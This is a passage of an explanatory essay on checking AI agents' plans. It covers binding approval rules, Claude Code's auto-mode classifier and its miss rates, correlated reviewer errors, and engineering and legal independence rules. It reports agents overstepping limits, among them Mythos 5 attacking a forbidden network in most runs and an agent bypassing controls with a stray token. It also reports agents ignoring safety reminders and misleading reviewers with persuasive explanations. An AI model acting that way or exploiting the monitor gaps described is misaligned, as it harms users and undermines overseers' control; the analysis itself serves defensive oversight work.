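
Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned almost three quarters of its tasks but remained about as helpful. Its helpfulness was already low, around 1 out of 3, and Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. This wouldn't hold for ordinary work. Every ToolEmu task contains a trap, so the experiment can't show how many harmless tasks the strict instruction would stop. Taken literally, the instruction would stop most of them, since an agent can seldom rule out every negative consequence.

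Quitting works quite well for the storage plan, because if the agent stops before step 3, the company just pays for some idle disks a little longer. But an agent that quits halfway through rebuilding a database may leave it unusable, so an agent should quit before the first step that can't be reversed. The Mythos 5 case supports this. XenoSpectrum notes that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that the models almost never stopped once they had begun.

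### The standby reboiler at Williams

People also fail to act on correct findings. The Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, had a distillation column with two reboilers, which are heat exchangers that boil the liquid at the bottom of the column. In 2001 the company added valves so that one reboiler could run while the other stood by. Closing those valves also cut the standby reboiler off from the pressure relief valve that protected it.

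In 2006, a hazard analysis team noticed that closed valves could cut off a plant's two reboilers from their relief valve, and recommended locking those valves open. Williams, the company that ran the plant, did this for the reboiler in use but left the standby one shut off. On 13 June 2013, while workers were dealing with a fall in the flow of hot water through the running reboiler, someone opened the hot water supply to the standby reboiler. Liquid hydrocarbon had collected inside it. The liquid heated up and expanded, and because the reboiler was shut off from the relief valve, it ruptured within minutes. The explosion and fire killed two workers and injured many more.

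The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted the failure to complete this recommendation properly among the causes. It also found that Williams had not analysed the hazards of that day's work or written a procedure for it. The 2006 team passed the first two of the four tests of a reliable analysis, because its premises were true and it found the hazard seven years before the accident.

### Pressure, ownership and recall

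Pressure to finish is the most obvious reason that agents fail to act on hazards they recognise. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a "compulsion to act" that weakens only when the prompt is forceful. Some of the institute's original tests mistakenly prohibited access to the network that the agent needed to solve the task. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten such runs. Pressure explains less at Williams, where the company had years in which it could have locked a valve open.

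The better explanation in that case is that nobody checked the finished work against the recommendation. HAZOP minutes name a person responsible for each action partly to prevent this. An agent's worksheet can also assign responsibility, but it will usually be to the agent itself. The model that wrote "ask each volume's owner" then carries out the action, decides whether it has done enough, and may lose the worksheet row when it next summarises its conversation.

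People and agents may also not have a known hazard in mind when they act. The workers at Geismar had no document at hand that connected the standby reboiler with the 2006 finding. The agents in the execution test had learned the relevant knowledge in training, but nothing prompted them to use it. Reminders help, as the rise from 14 to 45 per cent shows.

Reminders helped Mythos 5 much less. Its summary contained 16 of them, and it ignored them all. A developer therefore can't assume that a more detailed worksheet will make an agent behave more safely. The developer should repeat the finding just before the dangerous step if the agent has forgotten the hazard, but there must be a way to stop an agent that is set on finishing the task.

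### A binding rule between finding and action

A binding rule would take the decision to proceed away from the agent. A simple program would sit between the agent and its tools and hold certain commands until it received specific evidence. For the storage plan, the program might work from a table like this.

| Finding | Command on hold | What releases it | If that never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may still need the volume | Delete the volume | The recorded owner's approval, sent from the owner's own account | The volume stays |
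| Step 3 also destroys the backup | Delete the snapshot | Six months since the volume's deletion, with no request to restore it | The snapshot stays |

Whether such a rule constrains the agent depends on several details. The agent may add rows but not close them, because otherwise it could write "confirmed unused" and proceed. The type of command should trigger the hold, regardless of the severity the agent assigned, since models tend to rate their own actions leniently. The approval should cover a specific list of volumes, so that changing the selection in step 2 brings back the hold. The program must also control every route to the storage account, because otherwise an agent that finds a stray token, as the one at PocketOS did, could bypass the hold.

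The company has to give somebody else the authority to release disks whose owners have left. It can also undermine the rule by making approval so routine that people click through it.

None of these studies had agents write a hazard analysis and then measured whether they followed it, so there is no direct estimate of *a*. As a rough guide, suppose it is 0.45, the average pass rate with safety guidelines in the tests by Tang and colleagues. With *p* and *h* at 0.9, *c* at 0.5 and no checks against the world, the chance that the storage plan ends up safer is 0.38. A rule that never let a listed hazard through would raise that chance to about 0.86. The remaining risk comes from hazards missing from the list, which the program would stop only if they involved a command it already holds.

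## What a separate reviewer catches

A binding rule stops only the commands somebody thought to hold, while a separate reviewer can judge every command as the agent proposes it, including ones nobody foresaw. The reviewer can be a person, a different model, or the same model in a fresh context or a separate prompt, like the verifier Tang and colleagues tested. How much it catches depends on what it can see and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

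The best measurements come from auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a separate model approves or blocks the agent's actions instead of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward.

### How auto mode judges an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because a programmer can usually undo them. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. It works in two stages:

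1. A fast filter answers yes or no without written reasoning, and leans towards blocking.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad command, for example by claiming the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, which may contain misleading text from outside. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. When the classifier received only the agent's commands, it missed the least overreach but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

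For the storage plan, the classifier would receive a request to cut the bill and a command to delete forty volumes with their snapshots. It would have the advantage of not receiving the agent's false claim that the volumes are unused. It could flag the deletion of backups as unauthorised, but without the attachment records it couldn't detect that the finance team needs one of the volumes.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

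### Misses and false alarms in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude overreached during employees' work, and on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

| Stage | Miss rate, 52 overreaching actions | False alarm rate, 10,000 ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. A 17 per cent miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The 52 actions also include only overreach that an employee refused or a later check found.

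In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. It might also treat "cut our storage bill" as consent to destroy backups. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

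OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it denied 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions in a synthetic test set and approved 99.1 per cent of real requests. They keep the two roles separate because the main agent is trained to finish the task and so tends to treat an approval step as an obstacle. They caution that the reviewer offers no guarantees. Its 9.7 per cent miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because Anthropic tested its reviewer on real incidents.

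### What people approve

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands, and in March Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but people who see many prompts may also stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with the classifier on the same dangerous commands. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

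| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, even lower than their rate for all the commands. Using both reviewers would therefore have reduced the classifier's misses only from 116 to 110.

They also got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

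The test environment limits what we can conclude from these figures. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more alert after catching one. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89 per cent is weak evidence about borderline cases. Anthropic, which sells the product, gave no false alarm rate for this test.

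People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. The session was short, the prompts used plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so people had little chance to fall into a routine. Some of the overreach was also mild. In this group, 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21 per cent approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

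In another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants, using prompts that described each action without recommending a decision. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved them 46 per cent of the time. If a reviewer only refers suspect actions to a person, that person can therefore still approve many of the overreaching ones.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. A user may reject a plan without spotting a hazard, just because they prefer a different design, but the difference suggests that people still read plans. Someone who reads "delete forty idle volumes and all their backups" before work starts may well ask about the backups, but is less likely to ask at the 27th deletion prompt. An agent's hazard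 worksheet is therefore more useful alongside the plan than spread over dozens of prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Differences between the users or tasks in each mode could explain some of this gap.

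Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This doesn't conflict with the testers' poor results if such reviews are rare, because a person can closely examine one important request but not 50 in an afternoon.

### Requests with unstated limits

The classifier did much worse when researchers deliberately left the limits of a request unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. The classifier allowed 70.3 per cent of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9 per cent of the permitted ones. Auto mode doesn't review file edits, and when those are included, 81.0 per cent of out-of-scope actions went ahead. Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's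 17 per cent, because they designed the test to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The products' reviewers missed 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 93 per cent in Codex, and 80 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen Code.

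Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in its tools' output. For example, one user asked the agent to remove old files without saying whose, but the answer key allowed it to remove only the user's own. When the researchers resubmitted the same actions with a sentence stating the permitted scope, the reviewers made far fewer errors of both kinds.

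| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate for the original requests is higher here than in the live runs because its reviewer was inconsistent. The reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

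Stronger reviewing models didn't reliably help. With a stronger model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give verdicts and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. OpenAI had found in its own tests that stronger models were better reviewers. The results may differ because even a capable model can't apply a rule it hasn't been given.

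The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike many instructions from real users. They also helped the agents directly. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, so the reviewers had none to catch.

Some of the remaining errors came from weighing permission against risk. The reviewer in Codex rates how well the user authorised an action and how dangerous it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated authorisation as low for 30 medium-risk actions but still approved 16 of them, usually because they seemed small or reversible. A reviewer of the storage plan could make the same mistake if it accepted a low severity score in place of the owner's permission.

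### Commands with hidden effects

A reviewer may know what a request allows and still be unable to tell what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever cleaning steps a project's files define. Depending on the folder, it may delete leftovers from the last build or the source code. The researchers built Caper, a tool that runs each command in an isolated environment and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

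One test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a project's own tool destroyed a file it should have left alone. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the improvement came from the method. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the share fell only from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent.

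Wu and colleagues also had the reviewing model predict the effects instead of observing them. This prevented as much harm, but the reviewer blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0 per cent when it had observed effects. Agents in Chen and Chen's household game likewise chose better when given the true outcomes, but not when they used their own predictions.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its isolated environment. The storage plan deletes volumes on AWS's computers, so testing the real command would destroy the accounts, and a dry run wouldn't show that anyone needs them.

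### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 30 per cent of hazards. If their errors are independent, B misses 30 per cent of the hazards that A missed, so 9 per cent get past both (0.3 × 0.3). But if B misses 80 per cent of the hazards that A missed, 24 per cent get past both (0.3 × 0.8). B's overall miss rate is 30 per cent in both cases, so testing B alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

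If the agent is reviewer A, *h* is 0.7. The chance *c* that B catches a hazard the agent missed is 0.7 if their errors are independent and 0.2 with the 80 per cent overlap. With *p* and *a* at 0.9 and no checks against the world, the overlap lowers the chance of a safer plan from 0.74 to 0.62.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the two miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' errors, then

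joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If the agent and the reviewer each miss 30 per cent of hazards, the share they both miss is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is 9 per cent if the errors are uncorrelated and 30 per cent if they are identical. The 24 per cent in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71.

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program separately, and the versions run in parallel and vote on the answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (Leveson later developed STPA.) Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from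 one specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than expected. Some supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to a University of Washington course slide, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

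Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another than their accuracy suggests.

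In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Counting the majority view of 100 people as correct, each model was wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Together, the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

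If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of hazards and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both would miss the same hazard about 17 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from judging sentences, which is a different task from finding hazards.

Choosing a reviewer from another company helps less than you might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another version, that share rose slightly. Each model's own error rate also affects how often both accept a false claim, so a reviewer's miss rate matters as well as its origin. A different model can still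 be worth adding. In Song's study, GPT-5.4 caught planted errors that two fresh reviews by Claude had missed.

Kohli's models voted, but a cautious developer could let any one reviewer block an action. Under that rule, adding a reviewer can't increase misses, but it can increase false alarms. If two reviewers each independently block 10 per cent of harmless actions, together they block 19 per cent.

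For the storage plan, different information would probably help more than a different model. Someone in the finance team might be worse than any of these models at applying guidewords, but would know about the quarterly accounts.

### How an AI draft narrows the search

A person who starts from the agent's worksheet isn't an independent reviewer either. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI draft narrows what human analysts look for, in four ways:

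- The draft's categories influence what the analyst thinks of as a hazard.
- Checking the rows in the draft takes time away from looking for missing ones.
- An analyst who thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft may doubt it and drop it.
- Managers see that the draft took minutes and allow less time for the whole analysis.

For example, a reviewer reading the faulty worksheet for the storage plan could confirm that AWS refuses to delete attached volumes, then approve the worksheet's only row without asking who owns the unattached volumes.

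Siddique models the effect by assuming that a person working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI system finds 65 per cent. The four effects then multiply the reviewer's ability to find what the draft missed by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which leaves about a tenth of it. The person and the draft together find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

This is 17 percentage points below what the person would have found without the draft. Siddique compares this arrangement with three others.

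| Arrangement | Calculated share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, then one person reviews | 68% |
| People do the analysis, AI handles formatting and similar tasks | 84% |
| Three people and an AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| A person does the analysis, then an AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages are theoretical. Siddique chose the inputs as plausible illustrations and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The largest loss comes from the assumption that reviewers spend 70 per cent of their effort checking what the draft already contains. The comparison also favours the alternatives, because only the 68 per cent figure includes the effect of a shortened schedule. One result is also wrong. Siddique says that a draft must contain at least 74 per cent of the hazards for its reviewer to do as well as a person working alone, but the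 paper's own formula gives about 84 per cent.

The measured evidence that Siddique cites comes from work other than hazard analysis. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Other studies document automation bias, people's tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. These findings make the four effects plausible in hazard analysis, but don't show how large the effects are there.

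A reviewer can avoid much of the problem by listing hazards from the request and the plan before opening the agent's worksheet, and comparing the two lists afterward. Anthropic's classifier did measurably better without the agent's own account. Making a separate list takes a model very little time. It takes a person longer, so for human reviewers it makes most sense on steps that nobody can undo.

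## When outside review is required

Finding a suitable reviewer and doing the review both take time, so a company needs a rule for which of an agent's plans to send out for review. Engineers have written such rules for decades, and many of the rules require a more independent reviewer when the possible loss is greater.

### Independence in engineering rules

The US process safety rule requires a hazard analysis team to have expertise in engineering and process operations, and to include an employee who knows the process. It doesn't exclude the designer from the team. A non-binding appendix in the eCFR allows a team of two and recommends an impartial leader.

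Under the appendix, if a plant change has a minor and well-understood effect, an authorised person can go through a checklist and tell the people affected. A complex or significant change may need a hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The binding part of the rule requires the employer to inform workers whose tasks will change, and to train them, before the altered process starts up. An equivalent rule for the storage plan would require the company to tell the finance team before step 3.

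IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), which is higher when people depend more on the function. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the standard's 1998 edition for mines.

| Level | What a failure could cause | Recommended assessor |
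|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Injury that needs non-emergency treatment, or minor repairs | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | Serious injury, moderate repairs or a temporary shutdown | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | Life-threatening injury, extensive repairs or a prolonged shutdown | An independent department or a third party |

An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under review. According to Omron's guidance on the standard, a third party has separate management and resources but can belong to the same company. The full standard also includes SIL 4, which requires an independent organisation. Losing the finance team's accounts might count as moderate damage on the mining scale, so the plan would need at least one reviewer who had no part in it.

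Besides the size of the loss, Sammarco and Fries list complexity, new designs or technology, and a lack of experience with similar systems as reasons to choose a more independent assessor.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, is less strict. Nunns, of the engineering company ABB, notes in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* that the standard doesn't base the assessor's required independence on the consequences of a failure.

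The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes assessment from validation. Validation confirms that a system meets its requirements, while an assessor also checks whether those requirements are complete and sufficient. For the storage plan, validation would confirm that the agent had selected only volumes unattached for 30 days. An assessor would also ask whether 30 days is long enough to show that nobody needs them.

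ISO 26262, the car standard with safety classes from A to D, also requires stricter independence for higher classes, according to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* and 42HOW. Level I1 requires a different person to do the review. Level I2 requires a reviewer from another team who reports to a different manager, and I3 requires a reviewer from a department with separate management, resources and authority to release the product. The overall safety assessment needs I2 for class C and I3 for class D.

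The review of the hazard analysis itself requires I3 for every class, because the analysis determines the class. If the class also determined who reviewed the analysis, engineers who underestimated a danger would get a weaker review of that mistake. A company would have the same problem if it used an agent's own severity scores to decide which plans need an outside reviewer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

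Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a manufacturer's low rating of a hazard can go uncorrected. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function, lowered the nose when a sensor indicated the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

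Boeing analysed the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't and rated it "major" for normal flight, two grades below "catastrophic". The certification guidance allowed a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The rating made it easier to justify a design that relied on one sensor at a time.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it quickly, if necessary by switching off the motor that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. A US House committee later published an internal Boeing document that put the typical reaction time at about four seconds. According to the same document, a reaction slower than ten seconds had proved catastrophic in a simulator.

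In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had tested the assumption. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. That failure also makes the control column shake and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots on the two flights had to diagnose several problems at once, while the test pilots had only one.

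Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The original design could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final version by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing reconsidered the hazard but kept the "major" rating.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have challenged this, but it had delegated much of the work. It lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and it gave Boeing's staff more of this work as the programme went on. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

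The NTSB recommended that Boeing consider how all the alerts in a cockpit would affect pilots' responses, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. The international panel wanted manufacturers to have safety staff who were independent of the designers and had authority to influence the design. In December 2020, Congress restricted delegation by requiring the FAA itself to check the assumptions about human behaviour for a critical design feature before it can delegate review of the safety assessment.

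Independent review alone might not have been enough, because Boeing's assumption about pilots was broadly consistent with FAA guidance at the time. An outside engineer who followed the same guidance could have approved the same rating. Testing airline pilots in a simulator with the full set of warnings would have been better.

An agent reviewing its own plan gets far less scrutiny than Boeing's engineers did, and it can make the same kind of error. Suppose it rates the loss of the accounts as low severity because "the owner will notice and ask for the data back". The agent has counted the owner as a safeguard without checking whether the owner will know anything is wrong. The finance team wouldn't notice until the end of the quarter.

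### What the law requires of AI agents

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight and outside assessment only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include some systems used in areas such as recruitment and policing, and some AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 14 of the Act currently requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

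These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The act won't usually require an outside assessor even then. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before the 2026 amendments, providers carry out the required assessment of their own high-risk systems for almost all the listed uses. For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, the provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied the relevant standards or specifications. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a government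 to do such assessments. AI in regulated products follows the assessment rules for those products. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more uses.

These assessments examine a system as a whole, not each plan it makes. Article 14 comes closer to plan review in its rule for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance). At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

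An agent that tidies disks would probably not count as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component, but under the 2026 regulation that term excludes systems meant only for service efficiency, automation or convenience. The finance team could therefore lose its accounts to an agent that was never subject to the act's oversight rules.

Older safety laws still apply to companies that use agents. If an agent plans a change to a chemical process covered by the US process safety management standard, the employer has to follow the usual procedure for changes. The agent could draft the hazard analysis, but it couldn't be the employee with experience of the process whom the standard requires on the analysis team.

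Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to define points at which a person must approve an agent's action. Its examples include irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. Under that advice, step 3 of the storage plan would need a person's approval however confident the agent was.

Some AI companies also bring in outside assessors to examine their models and safety practices. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has assessed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Assessors may find that a model tends to underestimate risks, but they won't review its individual plans, such as a plan to delete a particular company's disks.

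### Five reasons to refer a plan

A company that uses agents therefore has to decide for itself which plans need outside review. Evidence from accidents and experiments suggests five reasons to send a plan out for review.

The clearest reason to require outside review is that nobody can undo the action. If a mistake is reversible, somebody can notice it and repair the damage afterwards, so an occasional miss in the agent's self-review may be acceptable. When the damage would be permanent, the review before the action is the last chance to prevent it, so a second opinion is worth most there, even though a good reviewer will still miss some hazards.

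A plan also needs outside review if it could harm people who didn't ask for it. A user can accept a risk to their own files, but not on behalf of colleagues who haven't heard of the plan. Agents are poor at recognising when this matters. In the experiment by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, they were almost as likely to act on shared or live systems as on contained ones. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to decide whether the risk to other people is serious enough to need a reviewer.

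A plan also needs outside review if it depends on an important assumption that the agent can't check. The agent can look up whether a volume is attached, but it may find no record of whether anybody needs it. A reviewer with the same records would have to guess too, so the plan should go to someone who has the missing information or can get it. At Equilon, the operators who trusted the cool flange needed someone who could calculate the heat inside the drum.

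New situations are riskier because nobody has yet found out what the analysis leaves out. Sammarco and Fries recommend considering a more independent assessor when a system has no service history, and the same reasoning applies to plans. A plan should count as new unless the company has carried out a similar one on the same system and checked the result. The agent's own sense of familiarity is a less useful test, because the agent may have read thousands of descriptions of storage clean-ups during training without any of them covering this company's disks.

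The last reason is that the plan would remove a safeguard, such as a backup, an alarm or an approval step. Removing it may cause no harm until something else goes wrong, so the agent can finish its task without noticing a problem. In the fault tree for the storage plan, deleting the snapshots made the loss of the accounts 20 times as likely. The agent can also remove a safeguard while filling in its worksheet, by deciding that the safeguard is unnecessary. For example, if it writes "no need to ask the owners, because the volumes are unused", it skips the step that would have shown that the volumes were in use.

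If any one of these reasons were enough, people would have to review far too many plans, because even sending an email is irreversible and many harmless tasks are new. A more practical rule would require outside review when a plan includes an irreversible step and at least one of the other reasons applies. It would also require review of any plan that removes a safeguard, since the resulting loss may come long after the review. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and a hospital should set it lower than a company testing software on invented data.

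In the revised storage plan, the agent asks every recorded owner before deleting a volume and keeps a tested snapshot for six months.

| Reason for outside review | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the action | Yes: step 3 destroys the volumes and their backups | No, for six months |
| It could harm people who did not ask for it | Yes: the finance team could lose its accounts | Yes, but recorded owners can object first |
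| The agent can't check a key premise | Yes: it assumes that nobody needs the volumes | Only for volumes with no recorded owner |
| The situation is new | Yes: this is the first clean-up of the account | Yes |
| The plan removes a safeguard | Yes: it deletes the snapshots | No |

The original plan needs outside review for every reason in the table. The revised plan doesn't need it under the suggested rule, although the agent still has to get the owners' answers. An agent can sometimes avoid a review by making its plan safer, which is a useful incentive. Deleting the snapshots after six months would be irreversible, so someone outside the plan should approve it. By then, though, at least one quarter-end would have passed, giving the finance team a reason to look for its volume.

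The agent shouldn't be the only one to apply these criteria, because it could find reasons to avoid a review. Software can recognise commands that delete data, remove backups or change permissions. For the other criteria, the company can require a review unless the agent provides evidence that it's unnecessary, such as an owner's reply or the record of an earlier clean-up.

The engineering standards are less helpful on who should do the review, because they define independence mainly by management and responsibility. That protects a reviewer from pressure to approve, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer has different knowledge or makes different mistakes. A fresh session of the same model is under no such pressure, but it may still treat an unattached volume as unused. For the storage plan, someone from the finance team would be a better reviewer. If the plan put customers' data at risk,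 the company should also involve someone who doesn't report to the manager who wants the savings.

### Keeping the reviews few and thorough

One objection to outside review is that it is slow and often perfunctory. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command when it appeared among routine prompts. Engineering reviews can be careless too. Nunns reports that assessors often can't give full approval because clients haven't formally reviewed and approved key documents. Some of the advice favouring independent assessment comes from companies that sell it, such as Intertek (2026). A perfunctory review can do harm if the approval makes everyone else less careful.

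This is a strong argument against asking people to approve every command, but a weaker one against asking them to review a few whole plans. Suppose a company's agents carry out 200 plans a month, each with 40 commands. Approving every command would mean answering 8,000 prompts. If 3 per cent of the plans met the criteria for outside review, people would have six to read, which would take two hours a month at 20 minutes each.

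A whole plan is also easier to judge than a single command. A reviewer who sees all three steps of the storage plan can notice that step 3 deletes the snapshot needed to recover from a mistake in step 2. A reviewer who sees only the deletion command may reasonably assume that the volume still exists.

The reviewer needs more choices than yes and no. Sammarco and Fries allow assessors to accept a system, reject it or give it a qualified acceptance, with a list of what must change. A reviewer of the storage plan could approve deleting the 30 volumes whose owners have agreed and withhold approval for the other ten. This would let most of the work continue and give the reviewer less reason to approve a doubtful step just to avoid blocking the whole job.

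The company should also check that reviewers are reading the plans. A high approval rate could mean that they aren't, or that most of the plans are safe. To find out, the company could occasionally submit a test plan that has a serious fault and disabled commands, and see whether the reviewer finds the fault. If reviewers keep missing such faults, the company should give them fewer plans or more information before relying on their approval.

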